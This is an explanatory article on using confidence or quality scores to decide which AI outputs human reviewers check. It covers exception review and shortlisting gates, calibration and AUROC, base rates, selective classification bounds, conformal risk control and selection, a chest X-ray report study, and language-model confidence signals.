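# When a system's own quality estimate decides which outputs reach human reviewers

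## What does it mean for a system's own score to decide what people review?

Many AI systems produce more output than people have time to check. A language model can write hundreds of candidate proofs for one open problem, or answer thousands of customer questions in an hour, while the number of experts who can judge the results stays about the same. A common remedy is to give each output a numerical quality estimate, or score, that predicts how good it is or how likely it is to be correct. A rule, called a gate, then uses the score to choose which outputs a person will review. The score may come from the system that wrote the output or from a second learned model.

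In mathematics, for example, Tao (2026, *Mathematics in the age of AI*) expects AI-generated proofs to pile up faster than mathematicians can verify them, and suggests that journals could triage submissions with automatic filters to save expert referees' attention. Although Tao adds that passing such a filter is no substitute for acceptance by other mathematicians, the filter would still decide which papers the referees read.

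### Two kinds of gate

An exception-review gate sends low-scored outputs to people and releases the rest unread. The US Postal Service has used a similar system for three decades. Its machines can read about 99% of addresses, and images of the ones they can't read go to a centre in Salt Lake City, where more than 730 employees work out where the mail should go. The centre receives about 2.3 million images a day, according to USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024).

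A shortlisting gate sends the high-scored outputs to people and discards the rest. Some phone cameras have one. Google's *Get a great photo every time with Top Shot* describes a feature that takes a burst of photos and automatically chooses the best. 9to5Google (2018) reported that the 2018 version captured up to 90 frames around the shutter press and saved at most two of them in high resolution as alternatives to the owner's shot.

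Exception review and shortlisting go wrong in different ways. In exception review, the dangerous error is a bad output that nobody reads. If a sorting machine misreads a handwritten 1 as a 7 and gives that reading a high score, the image never reaches Salt Lake City and the letter goes to the wrong house. In shortlisting, the dangerous error is a good output that nobody sees, such as the one frame in which the whole family was smiling, marked down for a blurred hand. The opposite errors are less serious because they mostly waste a reader's time. A scorer that occasionally gives top marks to nonsense is only a nuisance in shortlisting, because a person reads the nonsense and rejects it, but in exception review the nonsense goes out to the public unread.

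Reviewing only the exam marks that an AI system flags or is less sure about can leave errors undetected, even when its confidence is informative. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) compared an AI system's marks with official human ones. On one exam, the marks differed from the official scores by an average of 6.0% where the system's confidence was high and 17.0% where it was medium or low. On another exam, with 1,898 question parts, accepting every high-confidence mark that had no review flag would have left 1,724 marks unreviewed. Of those, 87 (about one in twenty) were more than one point away from the official score.

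Computer scientists have long studied exception review, mostly under the name "selective prediction". Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, trace one branch of the work to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Usually, a model makes a prediction, a confidence function estimates how likely it is to be correct, and the system accepts it if the estimate meets a threshold. Otherwise, the system abstains or, in the variant called "learning to defer", hands the case to a human expert. Two measures describe the result: coverage (the share of outputs the system accepts without review) and selective risk (the error rate among the accepted outputs).

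### Where the scores come from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and computes a probability for each token given the text before it. The score that takes the least computation is an average of the logarithms of these probabilities over the answer. It adds almost no work because the model has already computed the probabilities. But a false sentence can consist entirely of likely words, and as Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point out in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, none of these numbers is the probability that the answer as a whole is correct.

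Developers can also ask a model to rate the answer. The model may include a rating with its answer, such as 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, or developers may show the finished answer to the same model or another one in a separate call and ask for a verdict.

A score can also come from repetition. If a model answers the same question ten times and gives the same answer nine times, that level of agreement can serve as the score. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, had a model judge each candidate proof many times and used the share of "reject" votes as the score. A stricter version rejects a proof after a single negative vote, and a laxer one rejects it only if every vote is negative. Each vote takes computation, and in these tests extra votes helped at first and then stopped helping, presumably because they measure a judge's tendencies more precisely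 without changing them.

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 ways of estimating confidence in medical consultations. Ten used token probabilities, thirteen used consistency between repeated answers, and four used the model's own statements.

A developer who has examples with known outcomes can train a scorer instead. Alves and Vermeersch trained a small linear classifier, with 2,305 parameters, on a language model's internal activations, using answers that a program had already graded right or wrong. For commercial models that hide their activations, they built classifiers that use only the text of the passage, question and answer. A reward model is another kind of trained scorer. It learns from preferences, in which people or AI systems choose the better of two outputs, and then gives any new output a number. Developers can also use no-reference metrics, which measure quality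 automatically without a correct answer or original for comparison. Such a metric might rate a translation without a human translation, or a compressed picture without the uncompressed one.

All of these are predictions, and any of them can be wrong about a particular output. In contrast, Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, has an exact checker. Its core program, the kernel, tests each formal proof against fixed logical rules and returns a pass or a fail, with no threshold to choose. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement the author meant to prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) likewise notes that the kernel does not certify the translation of an informal problem into a formal statement, so a valid proof may prove the wrong thing. The Lean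 reference also puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category, which covers proofs that might exploit bugs or mislead the reader, and recommends checking them with several independently written kernels.

So a person still has to read the theorem, but not the proof. For most outputs people want checked, such as an essay, a diagnosis, or a research proof in ordinary prose, either no exact checker exists or translating the output into formal language takes too much work, so people have to use a learned score instead.

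### Calibration and ranking power

A score can be good in two separate senses. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches observed accuracy. If a score is well calibrated, about 90% of the outputs that score 90% are right. Ranking power is how reliably the score places good outputs above bad ones, whatever its absolute values. The usual measure of ranking power is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains AUROC as the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Random scoring gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

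A score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for ranking answers. Suppose a model answers 81% of questions correctly and attaches "81%" to every answer. The score is accurate, but a gate can't use it to select which answers people review, because every answer falls on the same side of any threshold.

Alves and Vermeersch tested eight different scores as gates for exception review, using a two-billion-parameter language model that answered about 81% of 10,705 test questions correctly. The model's self-ratings looked well calibrated, with an average gap of only 0.07 between stated confidence and actual accuracy. But their AUROC was 0.57, barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The ratings took only eight distinct values, and no threshold on them picked out a group of answers that was 95% correct, so a gate with that target could release nothing unread.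 A trained classifier had a larger calibration gap, 0.22, but an AUROC of 0.88, and a gate using it could release 62% of the answers unread and still meet the 95% target.

Why does the worse-calibrated score make the better gate? Because calibration is easy to repair. If outputs with a score of 0.5 turn out to be right 80% of the time, the developer can relabel 0.5 as 0.8. Relabelling of this kind changes the numbers and leaves their order alone. When Alves and Vermeersch applied a standard version of it, the classifier's gap fell from 0.22 to 0.006 and its AUROC stayed exactly where it was. No relabelling could have rescued the self-ratings. (The experiment used one small model, and about 98% of the questions came from a single reading-comprehension dataset, so the poor showing of self-ratings may not carry over to larger models. The arithmetic of relabelling does.)

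Scores that bunch together are a problem in medicine too. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that reported its confidence as a number from 0 to 1, and more than 60% of cases scored either 1.0 or 0.95. A clinic that wanted to accept the top half of cases automatically would have had to choose among cases with identical scores.

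AUROC is also limited because it summarizes the ranking over every possible threshold, whereas a gate uses only one. Two of the text-only classifiers that Alves and Vermeersch trained had the same AUROC, 0.80, but at the 95% target one could release 22.7% of the answers and the other only 9.0%, because it ranked more wrong answers at the very top. A good ranking also doesn't guarantee that any single answer is right. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that choose among fixed options and report a probability, measured AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.96. One of the systems still made 6 errors among the 819 answers to which it gave a confidence of 0.97 or more. That error rate is well below the 3% that a confidence of 0.97 implies, but an exception-review gate set at that level would have released all six errors.

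### What the base rate does

It is tempting to judge a gate by its overall accuracy, the share of all its decisions that are right. This can go badly wrong. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to choose, before answering, between solving a problem themselves and passing it to a stronger system. One model chose to attempt 82.4% of the mathematics problems, very close to the 81.8% it could in fact solve. It often picked the wrong ones, though, and only 79.0% of its individual choices were right. A rule of attempting everything would have scored 81.8%. (A different training method reached 87.8%.)

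Accuracy can mislead because of the base rate, the share of all outputs that are valid, or faulty, before any gate acts. When one class is rare, a gate can ignore it and still have high accuracy. If 2% of candidate proofs are valid, a gate that rejects every candidate is right 98% of the time but finds no valid proofs. For this reason, Nie and colleagues don't use accuracy as a measure.

Exception review has the same problem. In an example with 10,000 outputs, 500 are wrong, and the score flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones.

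| | Flagged, so people read them | Released unread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Right | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

People read 1,350 outputs instead of 10,000, and the error rate among the 8,650 that go out unread is about 1.2%, down from 5%. For many purposes that is a worthwhile trade. The gate's decision to flag or not is correct for 8,950 of the 10,000 outputs, or 89.5%, while a gate that flagged nothing would be more accurate, at 95%, despite catching no errors. About 70% of what the reviewers read is fine, even though the score catches four errors in five, because correct outputs are so much more common than wrong ones that the tenth of them flagged by mistake outnumbers the errors caught.

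Medical statisticians have argued over whether AUROC misleads in the same way when the thing sought is rare. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds no grounds for calling it misleading, since it measures how well a score separates two groups and was never meant to weigh the consequences of mistakes. The guidance agrees, though, that AUROC is not a complete measure of performance. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancer in patients with an oesophageal disorder, stresses that where disease is rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms. The two positions are compatible, because making valid outputs rarer changes how much people have to read but need not change a score's AUROC.

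For shortlisting, Nie and colleagues give a formula for that reading load. The average number of candidates that people must review for each valid one that gets through the gate is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

Here p is the base rate, the share of all candidates that are valid. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of invalid candidates that the gate rejects. FNR, the false negative rate or false-rejection rate, is the share of valid candidates that it rejects. The numerator of the fraction is the share of all candidates that are invalid and pass the gate, and the denominator is the share that are valid and pass. The 1 counts the valid candidate itself, which a reviewer also has to read.

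Suppose 2% of candidates are valid and the gate wrongly rejects 5% of those. Out of 10,000 candidates, 200 are valid and 190 of them reach reviewers. If the gate rejects 60% of the invalid candidates, 3,920 invalid ones also get through, and reviewers read about 22 candidates for each valid one. If it rejects 90%, only 980 get through, and reviewers read about 6 for each valid one. Without a gate, they would read 50. A lower base rate can cancel the gate's benefit. If only 0.2% of candidates are valid, reviewers read about 54 for each valid one, even with the better gate.

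A low reading load can also mean that the gate is rejecting many valid candidates. A much harsher gate might reject 99% of the invalid candidates and half of the valid ones. If 2% of candidates were valid, people would read only about two candidates per valid one, but 100 of the 200 valid proofs would be lost. The formula misses this loss because it counts only the candidates that pass the gate. For this reason, Nie and colleagues, who also propose a checking method called OSVerify, first set a ceiling on the false-rejection rate and then look for the gate that rejects the most invalid candidates within that limit.

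## What can a confidence threshold guarantee?

A developer can easily keep an error rate below a ceiling on outputs that people have already checked, but guaranteeing the same for outputs that nobody will read is harder. Statisticians have developed several such guarantees, all based on a score threshold. They differ in which error rate they limit and in how strong the guarantee is.

### The best rule when the probabilities are known

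The oldest result covers an ideal case where a system knows the exact probability that each of its answers is right. C. K. Chow gave the best rule for this case in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The system takes its most probable answer and accepts it only if its probability reaches a threshold.

For a given number of reviews, no rule prevents more errors on average than a threshold on the probability that an answer is wrong. Suppose reviewers have time for 100 answers out of 1,000. Sending them an answer with a 40% chance of being wrong prevents 0.4 errors on average, while sending them one with a 5% chance prevents only 0.05. Any rule that releases the first answer and sends the second to review would prevent more errors if it swapped them. Once no swap helps, the reviewers have the 100 answers most likely to be wrong, which are the ones the threshold selects.

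The right threshold depends on the costs of errors and reviews. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 20%, so the system should release only answers that are more than 80% likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same figure to point out that the rule only requires knowing whether this probability is above 80%. The system would release an answer that is 88% likely to be right just as it would one that is 96% likely.

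The costs of an error and a review are often hard to compare, as with a missed tumour and ten minutes of a radiologist's time. A developer can instead fix the highest acceptable error rate and release as many answers as possible, or fix the share to release and make as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that a threshold on the chance of error solves both problems, as it does when the costs are given, though cases exactly at the threshold may need a random choice. They also proved that the score need not be a probability, as long as it ranks the answers correctly by risk.

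Chow's proof no longer applies in practice, because the probabilities are estimates. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that if a classifier is overconfident about one class and underconfident about another, a single threshold can't reproduce the best rule, but a separate threshold for each class may. They tested this on remote-sensing images of English farmland, using classifiers that labelled each pixel as sugar beet, potatoes, carrots, stubble or bare soil. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at rejection rates up to 20%. However, they chose the thresholds on the same pixels they used to measure accuracy, which favours five adjustable thresholds over one.

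### Risk and coverage

Without exact probabilities, developers have to measure how a gate performs. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes performance by coverage, the share of outputs that skip review, and selective risk, the error rate among those outputs. The gate in the earlier example with 10,000 outputs had a coverage of 86.5% and a selective risk of about 1.2%. Raising the threshold usually lowers both numbers, and plotting them for every threshold gives a risk–coverage curve. The curve shows how many more reviews a lower error rate would require.

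El-Yaniv and Wiener studied gates that guarantee zero errors, for problems in which one of the rules a learner might adopt is always right. The learner keeps every rule that fits its training examples and accepts a new case only if all the remaining rules give the same answer. That answer must be right, because the perfect rule is among them. If the number of possible rules is finite, the learner can accept a growing share of cases as it sees more examples. With infinitely many rules, it may never accept anything. For linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or plane, El-Yaniv and Wiener describe data on which any learner that guarantees zero errors must reject every case. Real problems rarely have a perfect rule, so practical methods allow a small error rate.

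### An upper limit from labelled examples

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a procedure for choosing a threshold that meets a target error rate with high probability. The procedure needs a finished model, a confidence score, and a random sample of labelled examples from the same source as future inputs. For any threshold, the developer counts how many labelled examples the gate would accept and how many of those the model gets wrong.

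Suppose the gate would accept 500 examples, and 5 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, but the true rate could be higher, since another sample might have contained 8 errors, or 12. If the true rate is b, the number of errors among 500 follows a binomial distribution. The upper limit is the value of b at which five or fewer errors would turn up only 5% of the time:

Σ (j = 0 to 5) C(500, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(500 − j) = 0.05

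C(500, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of 500. The solution is b ≈ 0.021, so the developer can state with 95% confidence that the selective risk is at most 2.1%, about twice the observed rate. Here, 95% confidence means that if many developers followed this procedure with their own random samples, at most one in twenty would state a limit that was too low.

A larger sample brings the upper limit on the error rate closer to the observed rate. With 50 errors among 5,000 accepted examples, the observed rate is 1% and the limit is about 1.3%. Showing that an error rate is very low takes many labelled examples, even if none of them contains an error. After 500 accepted examples without an error, the limit is still 0.6%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

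This calculation is valid for one threshold, chosen in advance. Developers usually try several and keep the one that releases the most outputs while still meeting the target, which makes it more likely that the chosen threshold met the target by chance. If a developer tests 20 unrelated gates, each with a true error rate of 2.1%, each has a 5% chance of showing five errors or fewer in 500. The chance that at least one does is about 64%, and the developer would pick that gate. Different thresholds on the same score accept many of the same examples, so their results are less independent than in this example, but the chosen threshold's measured error rate still tends to be lower than its true rate.

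The simplest correction is to divide the permitted chance of failure among the thresholds tried. Geifman and El-Yaniv search by repeatedly halving the range of possible thresholds, so with m labelled examples they try about log₂ m of them. With 1,000 examples they try ten, and each limit may fail 0.5% of the time instead of 5%. The chance that any of the ten limits fails is then at most 5%, however much the thresholds overlap. The correction makes each limit looser. For 5 errors among 500, the limit rises from 2.1% to 2.8%.

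Geifman and El-Yaniv tried the procedure on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, with a neural network that was correct about 93.5% of the time. They chose thresholds on about 5,000 images and tested them on another 5,000. With a target error rate of 1%, the gate accepted 78.6% of the test images, and the network misclassified 0.92% of those. With a target of 5%, the gate accepted 96%, and the network misclassified 4.9% of those.

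The upper limits they report look too low, though. For the 1% target, they allowed a 0.1% chance of failure and reported a limit of 0.99%. By their own formula, about 31 errors among some 3,900 accepted images should give a limit of roughly 1.5%. The error rates they measured on the test images don't depend on this calculation.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods instead provide a guarantee that holds on average. It requires the labelled outputs and the new output to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Random draws from a single source are exchangeable.

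Conformal risk control needs a loss, a number that measures the harm from each output at each threshold. For exception review, the loss can be 1 if an output is wrong and the gate releases it, and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can only hold more outputs back, so no output's loss ever goes up. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves a guarantee for losses of this kind that have a known maximum, B. The developer computes the average loss R(λ) on n labelled outputs at each threshold λ, and picks the lowest threshold for which

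n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target. The second term treats the next, unseen output as if its loss were the maximum. With 999 labelled outputs and a target of 1%, the left side is the number of released errors plus one, divided by 1,000. The developer can therefore lower the threshold until it would release nine of the wrong outputs in the sample, but not ten.

The proof starts with a hypothetical person who knows the right label for all 1,000 outputs, including the new one. That person could pick the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all 1,000 is at most 1%. Since the new output is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, its expected loss at that threshold is also at most 1%. The developer, who doesn't know the new output's label and assumes its loss is as large as possible, always picks a threshold at least as high, and a higher threshold can't increase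 the loss.

A threshold can be set to guarantee a limit on the share of all outputs that are both wrong and released. The selective risk, which is the error rate among released outputs only, can be higher than that limit. If the gate releases half of the outputs, a limit of 1% on all outputs allows an error rate of 2% among the released ones. The proof of the guarantee doesn't cover the selective risk because it requires a risk that never rises with the threshold, and the selective risk can. For example, if a gate releases 100 outputs and 2 are wrong, the selective risk is 2%. If a higher threshold then holds back ten of the correct outputs, the selective risk rises to 2 in 90, or 2.2%.

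*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes two ways to handle losses that can rise with the threshold. One replaces each output's loss with the largest value it takes at that threshold or any stricter one. This keeps the guarantee for small samples but makes the gate stricter. The other applies a similar adjustment to the average loss, and its guarantee holds only in the limit of very large samples.

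*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also states that the average in the guarantee is taken over both the new output and the random choice of labelled data. A different sample of 999 outputs would have led to a different threshold. In the example above, the true share of released errors would average about 1% over many samples, but for any one sample it could easily be from 0.5% to 1.7%. A developer has only one sample and can't tell whether it was a lucky one. Geifman and El-Yaniv's limit is more useful here because it is meant to hold for nearly every sample.

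### Conformal selection

Most developers want to limit the error rate among the outputs they release, and conformal selection does this for a whole batch at a time. Jin and Candès designed it in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022) for shortlisting in fields such as hiring and drug discovery, where a model's predictions narrow a large pool before expensive tests begin. The method limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of bad candidates among those selected. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applies the same mathematics to exception review.

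The developer begins by splitting the labelled outputs into two parts. One part trains a scorer to predict whether an output is acceptable. The other part, the calibration set, contains n outputs that the scorer has never seen. Each new output then gets a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of unacceptable calibration outputs that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 4 unacceptable outputs in a calibration set of 999 outputs score at least as high as a new output, the new output's p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. A small p-value means that unacceptable outputs rarely score that high.

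The developer still has to choose a cut-off for the p-values. A cut-off of 0.005 in a batch of 10,000 might let through 50 bad outputs, which is tolerable if the gate selects 2,000 outputs but not if it selects 60. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way of testing many hypotheses at once, adjusts the cut-off to the batch. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most αk/m, and selects the outputs with the k smallest p-values.

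For example, with 100 new outputs and a target of 10%, the kth p-value must be no more than 0.001 × k. If the twentieth p-value is 0.018 and none of the later ones passes, the gate selects twenty outputs. A p-value of 0.018 means that 17 calibration outputs were bad and scored that high, and the formula adds one for caution. At a rate of 18 in 1,000, a batch of 100 would contain about 1.8 bad outputs with scores that high, or 9% of the twenty selected, which is below the 10% target.

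If the calibration set is small, the gate may select nothing. With 99 calibration outputs, no p-value can be lower than 0.01. In a batch of 1,000 with a target of 5%, the gate then selects either at least 200 outputs or none.

Gui and colleagues tested the method on 8,000 trivia questions with two older language models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat. A program marked an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. The scorer used features such as the model's rating of its own answer and how closely 20 answers to the same question agreed. Over 500 repetitions, the average share of wrong answers among those selected stayed within the target.

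The number of answers the gate could release depended heavily on the model. With an error target of 5%, it released about half of LLaMA-2's correct answers and almost none of OPT's. About half of OPT's answers were wrong, compared with a quarter of LLaMA-2's. The researchers also tried taking the model's self-rating at face value, so that a 5% target meant releasing every answer rated at least 95%. This simpler gate let through more errors than the target allowed and released fewer of the correct answers.

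For the radiology test, the researchers trained a model to write reports on chest X-rays. They used CheXbert, a program that labels 14 possible observations in a report, to compare each new report with the radiologist's. A report counted as acceptable if at least 12 of the 14 labels matched. Errors again stayed close to the target, although the gate released a smaller share of the acceptable reports than it had of the trivia answers. In both tasks, about 500 labelled examples were enough to make the gate useful.

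The false discovery rate (FDR) is an average over batches, and a batch in which the gate selects nothing counts as having no errors. If the gate selected nothing in half the batches, and 10% of its selections were wrong in each of the others, the FDR would be 5%, even though every batch that reached reviewers had a 10% error rate. Selective risk pools all the selected outputs, so here it would be 10%.

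A gate that produces a shortlist can also meet a 5% false discovery rate target while discarding nine tenths of the valid candidates. Jin and Candès's guarantee is therefore more reassuring for exception review than for shortlisting, its intended use, unless the developer also limits the false-rejection rate, as Nie and colleagues do for proofs.

### What has to be true

All of these guarantees need labelled outputs that are a fair sample of the ones to come. If the inputs change after calibration, the proofs no longer apply. Several X-rays from one patient are also more alike than X-rays from different patients, so a calibration set with many scans of a few people contains less information than its size suggests. The labelled outputs must also be ones the scorer didn't train on. A developer can't simply use the outputs that a gate has already sent to reviewers, because those are not a random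 sample.

The developer has to fix the score before looking at the calibration data. A team could easily break this rule by accident, for example by running five possible scores and keeping whichever releases the most outputs. Bai and Jin (2024), in *Optimized Conformal Selection*, found that choosing a score this way pushed the FDR far above its target. The chosen score does well partly because it happens to suit the particular calibration set and batch, as does the best of 20 thresholds. Bai and Jin's corrected procedure allows the choice and keeps the guarantee.

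Experts' verdicts on held-back outputs can improve the score during selection, under strict rules about what information it can use. *ACS* (Gui, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that removes the least promising candidate, reveals its label, and may then use that label to re-rank the rest. It stops when the estimated share of bad outputs among the remaining new ones falls to the target. The guarantee still holds because the re-ranking never uses information that the rules keep hidden about the remaining candidates.

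Even when every condition holds, the guarantee applies only to averages. Any single released output may be wrong, and some kinds of output may be wrong much more often than others. For example, an overall error rate of 1% could consist of 0.5% on nine tenths of the outputs and 5.5% on the rest.

### Acceptable to whom?

Every method in this section treats the calibration set's labels as correct. If a program assigned those labels, the guarantee is about what the program would accept. Gui and colleagues acknowledged this problem with CheXbert, whose judgements can differ from human readers', and suggested repeating the work with human labels.

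In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) used MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, to write ten reports for each of 97 chest X-ray studies, each from a different patient. Two board-certified radiologists checked the 970 reports against the images in 12 categories, including pneumonia and pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung, which can make it collapse). A report was acceptable only if it was correct on every finding they judged clinically relevant, and 39.4% of the reports were. They also found 30 of the 97 original reports from the patients' records unacceptable by the same standard.

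Kontogeorgis and colleagues then compared these judgements with 14 automatic metrics, averaging over the ten reports for each patient. The CheXbert metric, which measures how well the positive findings in a new report match those in the original, had a correlation of −0.13 with the radiologists' verdicts (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.09), so there was no sign that a better CheXbert score meant a better report. The best metric, GREEN, had a correlation of 0.70, probably because it counts clinically significant errors and discounts minor ones.

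CheXbert has two weaknesses that help to explain the result. It treats the original report as correct, so a new report loses marks for correctly mentioning something the first radiologist overlooked. It also counts all errors equally, so missing a pneumothorax lowers the score no more than inventing a small change in a bone. Gui and colleagues' rule, which requires at least 12 of 14 labels to match, is a different measure from the one in this comparison, so its correlation may differ. But their rule has both weaknesses too. A report that missed a pneumothorax and got everything else right would pass with 13 matches.

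Kontogeorgis and colleagues also tested what happens to a conformal guarantee when the calibration labels come from CheXbert. The methods they used produce a set of reports for each patient and are designed so that, with a chosen probability, at least one of them is acceptable. Researchers use "coverage" for both this probability and the unrelated share of outputs released unread, so "success rate" is a clearer name for the probability. They calibrated the methods on 196 other patients, counting a report as acceptable if its CheXbert score was at least 0.4 out of 1. They then used the radiologists' verdicts to check the sets for the 97 patients.

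With a target of 70%, a method called SCOPE-Gen succeeded 67% or 68% of the time, depending on its settings, with about five reports in each set. Another method, CLM, reached 75% or 76%, but only by putting nearly all ten reports in the set. With a target of 55%, SCOPE-Gen again fell slightly short, at 53% or 54%.

Those shortfalls are small and, with only 97 patients, could be due to chance. But they don't show that CheXbert is a good substitute for a radiologist. When two in five reports are acceptable, a set of five will often include an acceptable one even if the selection is poor. The results also depended on the arbitrary cut-off of 0.4, as the figures for one version of SCOPE-Gen show.

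| What counted as acceptable in calibration | Reports per set, 70% target | Success rate | Reports per set, 55% target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert score of at least 0.4 | 5.00 | 67% | 2.00 | 53% |
| CheXbert score of at least 0.5 | 7.00 | 71% | 3.00 | 60% |
| CheXbert score of at least 0.6 | No valid set | – | 6.00 | 70% |
| Radiologists' verdict | 8.63 | 73% | 3.05 | 60% |

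A developer with only CheXbert labels couldn't tell which of the first three rows came closest to what radiologists want. At a cut-off of 0.6, the method couldn't meet the 70% target, and its sets for the 55% target were three times as large as at a cut-off of 0.4.

The last row comes from a different test, in which Kontogeorgis and colleagues repeatedly split the 97 patients into 77 for calibration and 20 for testing. With the radiologists' own labels, the method met both targets on average. For the 70% target, though, a doctor would have to read almost nine of the ten reports to find an acceptable one. A better threshold couldn't have helped much, because in another test even the full set of ten reports included an acceptable one for only 77% of patients.

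The study used one model and one collection of X-rays, and its 97 patients were those the radiologists had time for, not a random sample. Kontogeorgis and colleagues suggest using automatic metrics for large-scale monitoring, with a smaller set of expert verdicts to check that the metrics still agree with what doctors want. They didn't try GREEN as a calibration label, so it isn't clear whether a correlation of 0.70 would be enough. For now, a developer who wants to promise that radiologists would reject at most 2.1% of released reports needs radiologists to read about 500 accepted reports, as in the earlier example, and find no more than five unacceptable.

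## How well can current language models tell when they are wrong?

The guarantees in the last section hold for any score, but a gate that uses a poor score can release very few outputs. Five main kinds of score are available for language models, and each misses certain errors.

### Five confidence signals

Token likelihood scores an answer using the probabilities that the model computes for each token as it writes. A developer can multiply these probabilities or take their geometric mean. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, of which 19 have a probability of 0.99 and one, a date, has a probability of 0.3. Multiplying gives 0.25, a clear warning, while the geometric mean is 0.93 because the 19 likely tokens outweigh the doubtful one. But multiplying also lowers the scores of long answers, so 200 tokens at 0.99 each come to only 0.13. Both methods can give a popular misconception a high score.

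The confidence percentage a model states is the easiest signal to get, but it is generated text like the rest of the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn how people talk when they feel sure, but not how often those people are right. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that asking about the same answer in equivalent words can change the percentage enough to alter a gate's decision.

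Measuring agreement among repeated answers requires treating "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. Semantic entropy does this by grouping answers by meaning and computing −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers. If ten answers all have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. An even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.3. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing, but low entropy is less informative because a model can make the same mistake ten times.

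In self-verification, the developer shows the model its own answer and asks whether that answer is true or false. The score is the probability of "True" as the next token, divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". But if the model learned something false in training, the same falsehood can affect both the answer and the check.

A trained correctness predictor, or probe, such as Alves and Vermeersch's classifier, can detect patterns in a model's activations that never appear in its text. But it needs labelled answers to train on, and it may miss kinds of error that were rare among them.

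### What a self-check catches

In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested self-verification in five small open models, using two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge contains difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each model picked the option with the highest average token likelihood and then judged whether that option was correct.

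For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, self-verification helped much more on the science questions in ARC-Challenge than on TruthfulQA. When the gate accepted 80% of the answers, using self-verification instead of average likelihood reduced the error rate from 36.9% to 27.1% on ARC-Challenge and from 44.4% to 39.5% on TruthfulQA.

| Signal (Qwen2.5-7B) | ARC-Challenge: error at 80% coverage | ARC-Challenge: coverage at 10% error | TruthfulQA: error at 80% coverage | TruthfulQA: coverage at 10% error |
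|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | 36.9% | 0.9% | 44.4% | 0.4% |
| Self-verification | 27.1% | 46.3% | 39.5% | 0.3% |
| Summed likelihood | 23.5% | 33.4% | 37.5% | 11.8% |

The difference is larger at a 10% error limit, where a gate using self-verification could release nearly half of the science answers but almost none of the TruthfulQA answers.

Summed likelihood needs no second pass through the model, and it had the lowest error at 80% coverage on both tests. Part of its advantage probably comes from better answers, since summing also changes which option the model picks. On ARC-Challenge, self-verification was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.886 against 0.753), but it was scoring a different set of answers.

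Phalod suggests that a model may detect fragile reasoning yet miss a fluent falsehood, but notes that the two tests also differ in other ways. For two of the other models, self-verification on TruthfulQA performed at or below chance. TinyLlama's AUROC was 0.363, so its wrong answers usually got higher scores than its right ones. Size doesn't fully explain the failures, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B is slightly larger than Qwen2.5-7B but did worse than chance on both tests.

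### Stated confidence in larger models

Early chatbots could be very overconfident. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which Gemini had to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches. It predicted that it would get about 10 right, got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got about 14 right.

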